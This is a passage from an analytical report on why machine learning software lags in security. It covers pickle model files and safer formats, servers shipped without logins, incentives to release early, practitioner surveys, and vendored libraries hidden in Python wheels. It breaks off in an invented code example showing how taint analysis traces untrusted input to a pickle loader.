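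Kellas and colleagues counted popular repositories of any age, while Qin and colleagues counted only new ones, so their figures don't show that pickle's share fell from 44.9% to 9.3% in a little over a year. The comparison still suggests that people publishing new models choose pickle much less often. Kellas and colleagues may have overcounted somewhat by relying on file extensions, but probably not by enough to explain the gap, because only 580 of the 10,125 files that Qin and colleagues suspected of needing pickle from their extensions turned out not to need it.

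Attackers do exploit pickle. According to Kellas and colleagues, almost all the malicious models that researchers have found on Hugging Face use it. Some steal passwords and other credentials, and others open a connection that lets the attacker control the machine.

### Data-only formats, restricted loaders and scanners

One remedy is to store models in a format that contains no instructions. Hugging Face released safetensors for this purpose in 2022. According to the *safetensors* page on docs.rs, the file begins with eight bytes that give the length of a header. The header is JSON that lists each tensor, or array of numbers, with its name, number type, dimensions and the position of its data in the file. The numbers follow the header. The loader uses the list to find the numbers, and a file cannot make it import or call anything.

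Using safetensors doesn't make loading slower. According to PyTorch's *Safetensors* page, a program can map the numbers from disk into memory without unnecessary copying, and it can load a single tensor without reading the whole file. But safetensors cannot hold arbitrary Python objects, so the model's structure has to come from somewhere else, usually a library the user has already installed. If the library lacks the right component, the user may have to turn on `trust_remote_code`, which brings back the danger by allowing a downloaded Python file to run.

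Restricted loaders keep the pickle format but limit what a file can import. Whenever a file names a class or function, Python's loader calls its `find_class` method. A developer can replace this method with one that accepts only names on an approved list. In the Settings example, loading would stop at the first step unless Settings was on the list. PyTorch has a restricted loader that accepts a small set of PyTorch's own functions, and it became the default in version 2.6.

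A restricted loader works with many existing files, but harmless models sometimes need functions it does not allow. Kellas and colleagues inspected 1,426 of the most popular repositories that had only pickle models. In 219 of them (15.4%), PyTorch's restricted loader would have blocked at least one model. The maintainers of flair, a text-processing library, turned the restriction off so that their models would load, and flair's users lost the protection without choosing to.

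Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall to address this by making a separate list for each library. It analyses the library's source code to work out which classes and functions a genuine model could contain, and allows only those. It replaces anything else a file names with an inert placeholder, and raises an error only if the program tries to use it. In a test, PickleBall loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless models and blocked all 84 malicious ones. The best existing loader accepted 22% fewer harmless models.

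PickleBall's failures support the part of this explanation that blames Python. In Python, a variable can hold different types of object at different times, and an object can gain attributes while the program runs, so the source code does not always show what a saved model will contain. Qin and colleagues report that 36 of the 51 harmless models PickleBall rejected belonged to YOLO, a family of image-recognition models that rely on customised functions.

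PickleBall's perfect score against malicious models also calls for some caution, because none of the 84 models was designed to defeat it. Kellas and colleagues took 82 from earlier research on Hugging Face and built the other two to get past scanners. An attacker might still combine permitted functions in a harmful way, although Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack. In 2011, Slaviero showed that a loader could be unsafe even if it allowed only four of Python's built-in functions, and concluded that developers should trust a pickle completely or throw it away. That rule is too strict for a loader with a carefully chosen list, but his example shows that safety depends on which functions the list allows.

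Scanning requires no changes to the file format or the loader. A scanner reads a file's instructions without running them, compares the functions they name with lists of safe or dangerous ones, and reports anything suspicious. Hugging Face runs several scanners and displays the results on its website. People who publish models don't have to change anything, but scanners miss some attacks and flag some harmless files, and users can ignore the results.

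For ordinary weights, a data-only format is the best of these, because nobody has to judge which functions are safe. A restricted loader makes more sense for the many older files that nobody has converted. A scanner is most useful to a model hub, which cannot control how its users load the files they download.

### Limits of the explanation

Replacing pickle with a data-only format such as safetensors does not remove the risk of bugs in the parser, the code that reads a file and interprets its contents. A safetensors header gives the position of each tensor, and a malicious header could give a position beyond the end of the file. A parser written in C or C++ that failed to check this might read or overwrite unrelated memory, and attackers can sometimes use such errors to run code.

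The developers of safetensors wrote its parser in Rust, a language designed to prevent most memory errors, and capped the header at 100 MB so that a malformed file cannot exhaust the machine's memory. Kellas and colleagues consider the format secure, citing independent audits. They are less confident about ONNX and TensorFlow's SavedModel, which contain operations that an attacker could abuse in some settings, though they knew of no real attacks.

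Even so, a parser bug is a much smaller problem than pickle's design. Maintainers can fix the bug in an update and legitimate files will still load, whereas removing pickle's ability to import and call functions would break the legitimate files that depend on it.

A better objection is that Java and Ruby have had similar flaws in how they rebuild stored objects, so Python alone cannot explain why machine learning ended up with so much exposure. News of vulnerabilities in Rails, a Ruby web framework, even prompted Lincoln Loop's post about pickle. The habit of downloading and loading strangers' files also matters, and Python did not create it.

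Pickle does not explain the missing logins either. If Dask exchanged all its messages in JSON, it would still run code for anyone who could reach its scheduler. llama.cpp's RPC server, which is written in C++, also has no login.

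## The view that research culture and release speed are the cause

Many maintainers who ship tools without logins know what they are leaving out, since they write warnings about it. The third explanation is that they ship the tools anyway because machine learning developers earn recognition for new results and for how many people use their work, and rarely suffer for leaving out a login. Companies that compete to support each new model have the same incentives and even less time.

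### From prototype to infrastructure

A researcher writing a tool for a paper needs it to work before the deadline. Only the researcher's group will run it, on its own machines, so adding a login would be wasted effort. If the paper does well, other groups and then companies adopt the tool for what it already does, and there is no obvious moment to stop and redesign it for a hostile network. By then, requiring a login would also break early adopters' scripts.

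llama.cpp's RPC server, which its maintainers call a proof of concept, is at an early stage of this process. vLLM's message-passing flaw came at a later one. According to Red Hat's *RHSB-2025-001 vLLM Distributed KV cache features* (2025), the flaw was in one of several experimental options for sharing the KV cache between machines. This cache holds intermediate results so that a model doesn't have to process the same text again. Companies that installed the affected versions for production received the experiment too, although it put them at risk only if they used it. Red Hat adds that vLLM inherits parts of its approach to security from PyTorch, so an assumption that suited a research cluster can end up in a company's complaints system.

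Release speed matters more once companies depend on a tool. Operators want to run a new model as soon as it comes out, and if one inference server can't load it, they can try another. *New VLLM Release*, a thread on the vLLM forum, says that new versions usually come out every two weeks and that the release of a new model can affect the exact date.

### Why shipping early pays

Economists who study security ask who pays when it fails. *Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) compares disputes over cash machines in the United States and Britain. An American bank that rejected a customer's complaint had to prove the customer wrong, whereas a British customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. British banks grew careless and suffered widespread fraud, while American banks spent less on security and had much less fraud. Machine learning tools resemble the British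 case, since the maintainer chooses the default settings and the operator bears the losses from a break-in.

Anderson also explains why companies rush to release software. Software is often worth more to each user when many others use it, because a popular program attracts add-ons and people who know how to run it. Since switching to a competitor later is also expensive, an early lead tends to grow. Anderson considers it perfectly rational in such a market to ship a product now and get it right by the third version. While competing for that lead, a company also has to please the developers who build on its product, and compulsory security makes their work harder, as requiring certificates would for newcomers to Dask.

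Users usually can't tell which products are insecure, so they have trouble punishing the insecure ones. Anderson borrows an example from the economist George Akerlof. A town has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers offer the average, $2,000. Nobody will sell a good car for that, so only bad cars are on offer, and once buyers notice, the price drops to $1,000. Software buyers have the same difficulty, and *The Economics of Information Security* (Anderson and Moore, 2006) adds that often even the company selling a program doesn't know how secure it is.

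Most machine learning tools are free, so their prices can't fall, but much of the argument still applies. Their maintainers compete for users, who can compare speed and supported models in an afternoon but can't compare security as easily. However, these tools are more transparent than used cars, because anyone can read the code, and the maintainers of Ray and vLLM publish their products' weaknesses. An operator who has read vLLM's security guide probably knows more about vLLM's risks than most buyers of commercial software know about the risks of what they buy. The hidden-quality problem is therefore worst for operators who never read the guide.

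The same economics may help explain why pickle lasted so long. Anderson and Moore point out that a protective technology can be worth adopting only after enough other people have adopted it, so everyone waits. A safer model format has this problem, because publishers gain little from using it until loading programs support it, and the developers of those programs gain little from supporting it until publishers use it. SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote machines securely, spread because each firm that adopted it benefited immediately. Safetensors may have had a similar advantage, since users could load a single tensor without reading the whole file.

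Anderson and Moore also predict that a company that has won its market will add security, and too much of it, to lock customers in. Ray partly fits this prediction. It added a login only after it had become popular, but the login is a free token that doesn't tie anyone to a supplier.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A company maintains a free inference server and earns money by hosting it for customers. A popular model has just come out, and the company can support it today without a login or in a month with one. One thousand operators run the free version on their own machines and will install the update whenever it arrives.

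| Effect of releasing today | Company | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting contracts that would otherwise go to a rival | +$200,000 | |
| Emergency repairs after break-ins | −$20,000 | |
| A month's earlier use, worth $100 to each operator | | +$100,000 |
| Break-ins at 2% of operators, costing $50,000 each | | −$1,000,000 |
| **Total** | **+$180,000** | **−$900,000** |

The company gains $180,000 by releasing today, and the operators lose five times as much. Each operator gains $100 but loses an average of $1,000, so an operator who knew these figures would prefer to wait. The company would also prefer to wait if it had to pay more than 18% of the cost of the break-ins.

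Waiting is less useful when the company has a competitor. If half the operators would switch to an equally insecure competitor during the month, the delay would prevent only 10 of the 20 break-ins, and the company would still lose its contracts.

The result depends heavily on the 2% break-in rate. If only 0.2% of operators suffered a break-in, their losses would equal the $100,000 that the earlier use is worth to them. Below that rate, they would be better off with the early release. Operators on well-isolated networks may well be in that position, so someone who holds the trusted-network view can accept this economic argument and still think the maintainers chose correctly.

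### What practitioners said

Several studies have asked people who work with machine learning about security, but most of them concern attacks on models, such as corrupting the training data, designing an input that the model will misclassify, or reconstructing private data from the model's answers. None of these attacks requires an open port or a malicious pickle file, so the studies are only indirect evidence about tools that lack logins.

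Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security, who were sometimes the same person, at each of 28 organisations. Of the 25 organisations that gave a satisfactory answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems, though all the organisations interviewed knew the standard process for developing ordinary software securely. Most worked in fields such as finance, healthcare and cybersecurity. One analyst was more worried about phishing and malware, and thought attacks on models looked "futuristic".

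The interviewers also asked which attack would hurt each organisation most. Corrupted training data was the most common answer, with 10 votes, and nobody chose an attack through software dependencies. Many security analysts expected that the algorithms in TensorFlow and PyTorch had already been tested against attacks. Siva Kumar and colleagues suggest that the analysts assumed this of any library from a company like Google or Facebook.

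*I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems* (Boenisch, Battis and colleagues, 2021) reports an online survey run between July and October 2020. Excluding students, the sample was 83 practitioners, most of them in Europe. Although 65% said that securing models was important or very important, 24% had never heard of any of four attacks on models. The title comes from a participant who had never considered security "mainly because they are research oriented rather than production oriented systems".

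That remark nearly summarizes the research-culture view, but the survey's numbers support the view less well. Average awareness was only slightly higher in industry than in academic research, and neither academic qualifications nor company size made a significant difference. Years of machine learning experience had the strongest effect, with a moderate correlation of 0.36. People who developed their own models or tools were more aware than those who only applied existing libraries. If that holds for maintainers, they are probably better informed than the people who use their software.

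*Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (Mink, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed account of everyday pressures. It draws on interviews averaging 80 minutes with 21 data scientists and engineers, recruited mainly through the freelancing website Upwork. Nearly half did not know about attacks on models, and only one had put a defence in place. Several blamed deadlines, and one said projects were "squeezed into very short time intervals". Others mentioned cost, or clients who would not accept a less accurate model. Security teams often worked separately from machine learning teams, and in many cases nobody had decided who was responsible for protecting the model.

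When asked how they would add a defence, many participants said they would look for one in the libraries and platforms they already used. The analysts in the earlier interviews also trusted well-known libraries. Yet the maintainers of those libraries tell operators to provide the protection themselves, so each side may be relying on the other. This is the most useful result for explaining missing logins, though it is inferred from studies of a different problem. The participants were also users of machine learning tools, such as a freelancer who forecasts sales, so their answers don't explain why Ray's developers left out authentication.

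Newer studies have not filled this gap. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, found that people with a background in security worried more about attacks on models, whereas a background in machine learning made no significant difference. But they surveyed only 12 professionals, some of whom they recruited at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity. The probability of seeing so strong a link by chance was 3.5% for work experience in security and 5.6% for machine learning, and in a sample this small, one person's answer could account for the difference between those figures. In *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), a study of views in industry, some participants felt that security was not keeping up with AI in general.

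*Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) classifies the security problems that developers of AI projects report into 32 types, and unsafe deserialization is among the most frequent. This confirms that familiar software flaws are common in AI projects but doesn't explain why developers introduce them. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) is more relevant to speed. Of the 14 developers it observed using AI coding assistants, 12 did not mention security in their first instructions. One participant blamed executives for pushing AI adoption without understanding the risks. Another was satisfied with the assistant's code in the study but would not have been at work, so the experiment may exaggerate the carelessness. The study also wasn't about machine learning tools, and if developers everywhere feel this pressure, the pressure alone can't explain why these tools would be worse than others.

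### Security practices in research software

If research culture is to blame, research software in general should have weak security practices. Two studies tested this with OpenSSF Scorecard, a program that scores public code repositories out of 10 for practices such as reviewing changes before they are merged into the main version of the code.

In *Evaluating Software Supply Chain Security in Research Software*, Hegewald and Beyer (2025) scanned 3,248 repositories from all disciplines. Most of the software had passed peer review at a journal. The average Scorecard score was 3.5, well below the 7 that the tool's developers recommend. Code review was particularly weak, averaging 1.45, and only 15.1% of the repositories required someone to approve a change before it was merged. An earlier study of Python packages found an average of 4.79, but it used an older, more lenient version of Scorecard.

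Some of these low scores have little to do with haste. Of the projects that Scorecard could check for recent activity, 63.5% scored zero because they were archived or inactive. Hegewald and Beyer suggest a lack of awareness, knowledge or resources as possible causes, but call this speculation.

*Operationalizing Research Software for Supply Chain Security* (Kalu, Thiruvathukal and colleagues, 2026) scored 5,937 research projects and compared them with 2,575 repositories from the Apache Software Foundation, a well-established host of open-source software. The median score was 2.9 for the research projects and 3.9 for the Apache projects. Among the main groups of research projects, those maintained by individuals scored lowest, at 2.7. Projects run by companies scored 3.0, those run by research groups scored 3.1, and those run by a community or foundation scored 3.6, close to the Apache figure.

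Companies did no better than research groups, which weakens the view that research culture is the cause. Whether a project belongs to an organisation with settled rules for accepting code seems to matter more than whether academics wrote it. However, foundations may attract projects that were already well run. Scorecard also measures how people develop software, not how safe the software is. A project could review every change, score highly, and still ship a server without a login because the reviewers agreed it didn't need one.

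### Review and staffing at vLLM

According to Anderson and Moore, testing improves with everyone's combined effort, but the correctness of a program can depend on its most careless programmer. They advise software companies to hire more testers and fewer, better programmers. A popular open-source project can't easily restrict itself to a few excellent programmers, because it accepts code from anyone who offers something useful. It has to rely on review and testing to catch mistakes.

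vLLM releases quickly but not carelessly. According to vLLM (2026), every proposed change goes through automated checks. The maintainers also measure speed and accuracy to catch problems that these checks would miss, and they review the evidence before each release. They acknowledge that the range of features that makes vLLM attractive is also what they have to defend with every change. But they present these checks mainly as ways to catch changes that break the software, and an insecure default can pass such a test because the software works as its developers intended.

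vLLM was already in wide use when it set up a formal security team. A developer posting as russellb (2024) proposed the team, and another developer approved the proposal in December 2024. In the documentation for version 0.8.0, vLLM's *Vulnerability Management* page named two people to contact about urgent problems, one of them with a Red Hat email address. A later version of the page names four. In August 2025 the project also began to warn distributors of open-source operating systems about flaws before making them public. Sidhpurwala (2025) announced this policy from another Red Hat address in *Security pre-notification policy for vLLM project*. These changes are progress, although a list of contacts doesn't show how many hours anyone spends on security or who pays for them. Red Hat's involvement suggests that part of the work depends on a company that sells products based on vLLM.

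Public records give only a rough idea of how quickly the team responds. The vulnerability database GCVE (2025) lists CVE-2025-62372 as reserved on 10 October 2025 and published six weeks later. The flaw may have been reported earlier, and one case can't establish a pattern. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Vllm package* describes a less favourable case, in which the maintainers had fixed three flaws of the same type but missed another in a different part of the code. A team with more time might have searched for related flaws after the first report, a step that NIST's advice on root causes implies, but slower projects miss them too.

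vLLM probably has more help than most projects. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025) examined 52 projects built around large language models and found proposed changes dealing with vulnerabilities in only nine. More popular projects tended to have more of them. Some of the others may have updated a vulnerable component without mentioning security, so the figure probably understates the work done.

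The shortage of maintainers' time extends well beyond machine learning, and AI has made it more obvious by finding many flaws. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of language models in vulnerability research, the time from report to fix has not changed noticeably, and three companies now fix flaws in their own code at many times their earlier rate. But most flaws reported in bulk remain unfixed. One programme, Patch the Planet, lists 506 of 2,118 reported flaws (24%) as fixed in its November 2026 figures. Companies with paid staff can evidently fix more flaws when they receive more reports, which is hard for volunteers to do.

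### Objections

Rapid releases can improve security, because a project that publishes a version every two weeks can deliver a fix within that time. Google's Chrome browser also changes constantly, and *SoK* found that Chrome's developers fixed problems faster when the report named an AI system. Release speed matters less than whether someone has the time and authority to hold back an unsafe feature.

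Research culture doesn't prevent secure defaults either. IPython Parallel and Octave's parallel server require authentication by default, although they had much the same users as Dask.

A lack of security expertise probably doesn't explain the defaults in TensorFlow and PyTorch. Both tools accept work from any machine that can connect, even though they came from Google and Facebook, which had large security teams. Incentives could still explain the defaults, because a security team can't do much if the company wants its library to be as easy as possible to adopt. But the companies may also have judged, as their documentation says, that the features belonged on private networks and that checks would slow them down. Either explanation would lead to the same defaults, so the defaults alone can't confirm the economic argument.

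A last objection is that volunteers owe their users nothing. llama.cpp's maintainers, for example, give their software away and are open about its risks. Operators who dislike these terms can add their own protection or use something else. If volunteers had to pay for every break-in, many would sensibly stop publishing their work. This is a good defence of volunteers, but it doesn't help the people whose records are on the operator's machines, who never chose the software. It is also much weaker for companies that give a tool away to sell hosting or support, because they profit from its popularity and can afford to make it safer.

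## The view that the dependency stack is too large to secure

A company with enough money can secure its own code, but most of the code in a machine learning tool comes from elsewhere. According to the fourth explanation, this is the root cause of the security lag. An inference server depends on packages from many separate projects, and some of those packages contain unlisted copies of other people's software. Nobody can check all of this code, so flaws get in however careful the maintainers are.

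### The layers under one inference server

vLLM 0.21.0, which came out on 15 May 2026, gives an idea of the scale. According to vLLM (2026), it directly requires 69 other Python packages, including FastAPI for answering web requests, Pillow and OpenCV for handling images, and PyTorch. Starlette, the web framework involved in the API key bypass that affected this release, isn't one of the 69. It arrives with FastAPI, which is built on it.

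Packages that arrive in this way are called transitive dependencies. Their number varies with the machine and the date of installation. The data-processing project Apache Beam publishes a full list of the roughly 290 packages in a container image that includes an older version of vLLM, 0.10.1.1. The image also holds TensorFlow, testing tools and nearly 30 packages from Google, so the figure for vLLM alone is probably between 100 and 200.

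The Python packages are only the top layer. Python is slow at arithmetic, so packages such as PyTorch do their intensive computation in native code, compiled code usually written in C, C++ or CUDA (NVIDIA's system for programming its GPUs). Native code often relies on shared libraries, which are files of ready-made routines for jobs such as decompressing an image, and many packages include their own copies. The next layer is NVIDIA's CUDA libraries, which account for 15 of the packages in Beam's image and handle tasks such as matrix arithmetic and communication between GPUs. The bottom layer is the GPU driver, which the operator installs on the machine itself.

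Much of this is hard to inspect. The main file of vLLM 0.33.0 for Intel and AMD processors is 336 MB, and the installation instructions now include a second command that downloads precompiled GPU routines. The release is on PyPI, the public index from which most people install Python packages. None of its files there has provenance metadata, a verifiable record of how a file was built or published, and PyPI's operators warn that they don't audit what they distribute.

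### How system libraries get into a Python package

People usually install Python packages as wheels. A wheel is a zip file that the installer unpacks without compiling anything, so it has to contain finished native code that runs on many versions of Linux. Since those versions come with different libraries, developers put copies of the ones they need inside the wheel, a practice called vendoring. Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications*, trace how this happens in igraph, a package for analysing networks that uses the system library libxml2:

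1. An automated build starts in a container with a deliberately old version of Linux, so that the result will also run on newer ones.
2. The build installs libxml2 from that Linux version's own packages and compiles igraph's native code to use it.
3. A tool called auditwheel works out which libraries the code needs that a user's machine might lack.
4. It copies them into the wheel under new file names and changes igraph's native code to load the copies.
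5. The developers upload the wheel to PyPI.

An operator who later updates libxml2 through the operating system replaces only the system's copy. igraph still loads its own copy, which has a different name and sits in a different folder, and the operating system's package manager has no record of it. Any flaw in igraph's copy remains until igraph's maintainers rebuild the wheel and the operator installs the new one. The Python standard for these wheels warned that developers who bundle a library such as OpenSSL, which handles encryption, "assume responsibility for prompt updates".

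Alexopoulos and colleagues found vendored libraries in only 1,878 of the 100,000 most popular Python packages. But so many other packages depend on those 1,878 packages that the libraries affect 28% of PyPI.

Rebuilding a wheel doesn't guarantee up-to-date libraries either. One common build image, manylinux2014, uses CentOS 7, which stopped receiving security updates in June 2024, so developers who still build on it may be copying in libraries with known flaws. Even on a supported image, they can copy in old libraries if they pin the image's version and don't update its packages before building. vLLM's current wheels are tagged for a newer generation of images, whose version of Linux is supported until 2029.

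### The libwebp flaw

Many maintainers had to deal with a vendored library in September 2023, when attackers were exploiting a flaw in libwebp, which reads WebP images. The flaw, CVE-2023-4863, let a malicious image write data outside the memory set aside for it. Larson (2025), a security developer at the Python Software Foundation, points out in *Unmasking Phantom Dependencies with Software Bill-of-Materials as Ecosystem-Neutral Metadata* that the flaw was exploitable through Pillow.

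Each package with its own copy of libwebp needed its own fix. Pillow's maintainers released new wheels containing libwebp 1.3.2 on 15 September, according to Pillow's *10.0.1 (2023-09-15)*, and an advisory, OSV's *PYSEC-2023-175* (2023), followed on 20 September. OSV's *PYSEC-2023-174* (2023), an advisory for another image package, imagecodecs, appeared the same day and lists the fixed version as 2023.9.18, which suggests a release on 18 September. The advisory for OpenCV's Python package, OSV's *PYSEC-2023-183* (2023), came out on 29 September and lists 4.8.1.78 as the first safe version. The advisory for a smaller package, pywebp, OSV's *GHSA-f9pm-4g9p-6vm3* (2023), did not appear until 6 October.

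Three weeks is reasonable for four projects, and Pillow's maintainers were quick, but the advisory records were less reliable. GitHub keeps a separate advisory database and did not publish its entry for OpenCV until 30 August 2024 (OSV's *GHSA-qr4w-53vh-m672* (2024)). A scanner that used only GitHub's entries could therefore have missed the flaw for 11 months after the first advisory.

The first OpenCV advisory covers every earlier version of opencv-python. Safety's *PyPi* (2023), an entry in a security company's database, lists only the macOS wheels of the closely related opencv-python-headless as affected. Developers build a separate wheel for each platform, so two people with the same version of a package can have different bundled libraries. An advisory that gives only a version number may therefore alarm people who never had the faulty copy.

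vLLM now requires both Pillow and opencv-python-headless. When it serves a model that accepts images, strangers can send it files to decode. Another flaw of this kind could therefore expose a server to attack even though its operator had installed every update the operating system offered.

### Why scanners miss the copies

Operators mostly look for such problems with software composition analysis tools, which list a program's third-party components and match them to known vulnerabilities. For Python, these tools rely on the names and versions that packages declare, and until 2025 a wheel had no standard place to declare a vendored library. Larson calls these undeclared components phantom dependencies, a term from the security company Endor Labs. Larson scanned an installation of Pillow with two common tools, OSV-Scanner and Syft, and neither detected any of the 16 shared libraries in Pillow's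 wheel.

Larson also searched the 5,000 most downloaded packages and found that 212 contained libraries added by auditwheel. Of those, 37 included OpenSSL's encryption library. Both figures are minimums, because roughly half the packages that bundle such libraries don't use auditwheel to do it.

Scanners that do inspect the contents of wheels tend to make the opposite mistake, reporting vulnerabilities that don't apply. Linux distributions often backport fixes, which means they repair an old version of a library without moving to a new one. Debian 9, for example, still has OpenSSL 1.1.0l, but Debian's maintainers have revised their package of it 11 times and fixed 25 CVEs. A tool that checks only the version number will report all 25. Alexopoulos and colleagues tested four tools on vendored libraries and found that only 26% to 33% of the vulnerabilities the tools reported applied to the file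 in question.

Alexopoulos and colleagues' own tool, PyXSieve, works because auditwheel changes a library's labels but not its code. It fingerprints the code and searches for a match in a database of past Linux packages, which reveals the exact revision. On a test set of 217 files, PyXSieve raised no false alarms and found 99.5% of the real vulnerabilities. The comparison favors PyXSieve somewhat, because they used its fingerprints to determine the correct answers for 188 of those files. However, an exact match is strong evidence of where a library came from, and they also checked 97 files without a match by hand and found PyXSieve's answers correct every time.

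Checking even a perfect inventory of dependencies against a vulnerability database finds only the flaws listed there. *PyPitfall* (2025), a study of vulnerable dependencies across PyPI, collected 67 CVEs in Python packages from two general databases and found that 26 of them were missing from the Python community's own advisory database.

### Bills of materials

The proposed remedy for phantom dependencies is a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. Larson's *PEP 770* (2025) reserves a folder for these lists inside each wheel, and Python's developers accepted the proposal on 11 April 2025. Installers have to copy the folder so that a scanner can read it later. The lists are optional, but build tools can write them automatically, so most maintainers need not do anything. When Larson rebuilt Pillow with a trial version of auditwheel that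 wrote the list, a scanner found all the libraries it had previously missed.

Adoption began quickly. Later in 2025, according to Larson's *PEP 770 was accepted in April, what's happened since?*, more than 300 projects on PyPI already shipped the lists. Three widely used build tools, including auditwheel, had adopted the standard, as had Red Hat and the Linux distribution Fedora, which wanted fewer false alarms from scanners.

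The gaps are still large. Only 881 of the 1,878 packages with vendored libraries use auditwheel, which lists libraries copied from a Linux distribution but not those the developers compiled themselves. Wheels published before auditwheel began making these lists have none. For now, a bill of materials is often incomplete, though an operator who sees one might reasonably assume otherwise.

### Pinned versions and extra package sources

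Finding a flaw doesn't help much if the operator can't install the fix. Of vLLM 0.21.0's 69 direct requirements, 16 are pins, which allow only one exact version. More than half of the 16 are PyTorch packages or other GPU code. In *Hard prereq on Torch 2.9.0*, a thread on the vLLM forum, a user who already had PyTorch 2.9.1 could not install vLLM properly because it required 2.9.0. An apparently automated reply warned against bypassing the pin because vLLM's native code is compiled for one specific version of PyTorch.

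Suppose PyTorch's maintainers released version 2.11.1 to fix a serious flaw. An operator running vLLM 0.21.0, which requires PyTorch 2.11.0, would have to wait for vLLM's maintainers to test and release a compatible version. vLLM's CUDA version generally follows PyTorch's, as its maintainers explained when vLLM 0.20.0 moved to CUDA 13.0. If the new PyTorch came with a new CUDA version, the operator might also need a newer driver, and replacing the driver interrupts every job on the machine.

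The layers can also conflict. PyTorch's standard wheels use CUDA 12.8, but vLLM's maintainers built their wheels for 12.9, and the mismatch caused runtime failures. They went back to 12.8, as they explain in *Downgrade default CUDA version to 12.8 for PyTorch cu128 compatibility*.

vLLM's maintainers themselves are probably not the main source of delay, since they published four releases between 27 April and 15 May 2026. Operators and the developers of other products often lag much further behind. Beam's list includes a package dated 28 February 2026, but its vLLM dates from August 2025, and 11 newer versions had come out in between. Beam's developers may have had good reasons, such as keeping vLLM compatible with everything else in the image. The result is still an image with a recent Pillow and an old PyTorch.

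Pins do stop an installer from picking up a malicious release on the day it appears. They delay fixes mainly for the GPU code, since vLLM doesn't pin Pillow or OpenCV and its operators could install a fix for another libwebp flaw as soon as those projects released one.

GPU code also makes it harder to know where a package came from. PyTorch's developers publish builds for different versions of CUDA on their own package index, and users tell the installer to search it as well as PyPI. According to PyTorch, this turned a one-line installation of vLLM into a complicated set of index options and pinned versions on some NVIDIA systems. PyTorch's index also carries general packages, including Pillow, with the same names as ones on PyPI.

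When two indexes offer a package with the same name, the installer has to choose between them. vLLM's documentation tells contributors who test new PyTorch releases to use a setting called `unsafe-best-match`, which compares the versions on all the indexes and takes the best match. An attacker could find a package that exists only on a private index and upload a malicious one to PyPI with the same name and a higher version number. Operators can prevent this substitution by recording the checksum of each file they expect. The vLLM instructions are for testers, so they are not evidence that ordinary users face this risk.

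### How many of the flaws matter

A vulnerable library does no harm if the program never calls the faulty part. Alexopoulos and colleagues chose one known flaw in each of ten common libraries and searched for these flaws in the latest versions of the 100,000 most popular packages. Where they found one, they checked whether a chain of function calls led to it from the package's Python code.

| Library | Packages with a copy | Flagged by version number | Actually vulnerable | Flaw reachable |
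|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 241 | 179 | 102 | 6 |
| FreeType (drawing text) | 64 | 54 | 34 | 3 |
| HDF5 (storing data) | 61 | 47 | 47 | 15 |
| PCRE2 (searching text) | 70 | 61 | 2 | 1 |
| All ten libraries | 756 | 538 | 273 | 39 |

Only about one in seven vulnerable copies was reachable, and a scanner that relied on version numbers would have raised nearly 14 alarms for each reachable copy. HDF5, which underlies the H5 model format, had the worst results.

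They also looked at 3,831 packages that pin a vulnerable version of another package, and only 312 (8%) could reach the flaw. The share is low largely because 3,424 of them pinned Pillow, where the flaw was in FreeType, and most programs that use Pillow presumably never draw text with it. Among the other 407 packages, 208 (51%) could reach the flaw. The share of packages that can reach a flaw therefore depends heavily on what the library does, and 8% isn't a safe guess for an inference server that decodes strangers' images. Reachability is also only a rough guide to danger, because an attacker may be unable to supply the input that triggers a reachable flaw, and the analysis can miss some routes through the code.

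These results suggest that "too large to secure" is an exaggeration. The stack is large, but just 23 library names account for a quarter of the copies that Alexopoulos and colleagues found. The repairs are often simple, such as running an update before rebuilding. Developers have fixed 54 of the 111 problems the team reported. One maintainer called the report "a good wake-up call that wheels need to be recreated more regularly", which suggests that some of these flaws persist because nobody had checked for them.

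Size doesn't set machine learning tools apart from other software, either. JavaScript projects, which get their packages from an index called npm, are notorious for long lists of dependencies. Package counts are hard to compare, because an npm package may be a few lines of readable code, while PyTorch is a single entry in vLLM's list but brings a set of NVIDIA libraries with it. Hidden native code is a more meaningful difference. Endor Labs named Python as one of the ecosystems that phantom dependencies affect most, but maintainers in other ecosystems told Larson that they had similar problems. An online shop that used Pillow to resize customers' photos would have had the same faulty copy of libwebp as a machine learning tool that used Pillow.

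Dependencies also don't explain most of the missing logins, because maintainers leave those out of their own code. They do help explain vLLM's message-passing flaw, which arose partly in a PyTorch component. But a complete software bill of materials probably would not have exposed the flaw. PyTorch's maintainers don't consider that component's openness a vulnerability, so a scanner would have had no entry to match.

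## The view that ordinary security tools cannot see the problems

Many teams run automated scanners on every code change and fix what the scanners report. According to the fifth explanation, these teams can still release serious flaws because the scanners were designed with websites and business software in mind. Scanners that list a program's components overlook many bundled libraries and sometimes omit disputed CVEs. The larger claim is about static analysis, which automatically inspects source code for flaws without running it.

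### How a scanner follows untrusted data

The simplest static analysers search for risky patterns. Bandit, for example, reports a call to `pickle.load` whether or not an outsider can influence the file. Taint analysis is meant to report only the dangerous operations that untrusted data can reach. The analyser's developers list sources, where such data enters a program, and sinks, operations that are dangerous if an attacker controls their input. The analyser marks data from a source as tainted and keeps the mark when the program copies the data, inserts it into a longer text or passes it to another function. It removes the mark if the data goes through a function that makes it safe. If tainted data reaches a sink, the analyser reports a flaw.

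*PyFlow* (Gu, Yan and Yao, 2026) illustrates this with a web page that looks up a user's profile. The program takes a user ID from the visitor's request and inserts it into a database query. The ID is tainted, so the query is too, and the analyser reports a flaw where the program sends the query to the database.

This invented program does much the same with a model:

```python
def load_pickle(path):
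    with open(path, "rb") as file:
        return pickle.load(file)

LOADERS = {"pickle": load_pickle, "safetensors": load_safetensors}

@server.post("/load-model")
def load_model(request):
    load = LOADERS[request["format"]]
    return load(request["path"])
```

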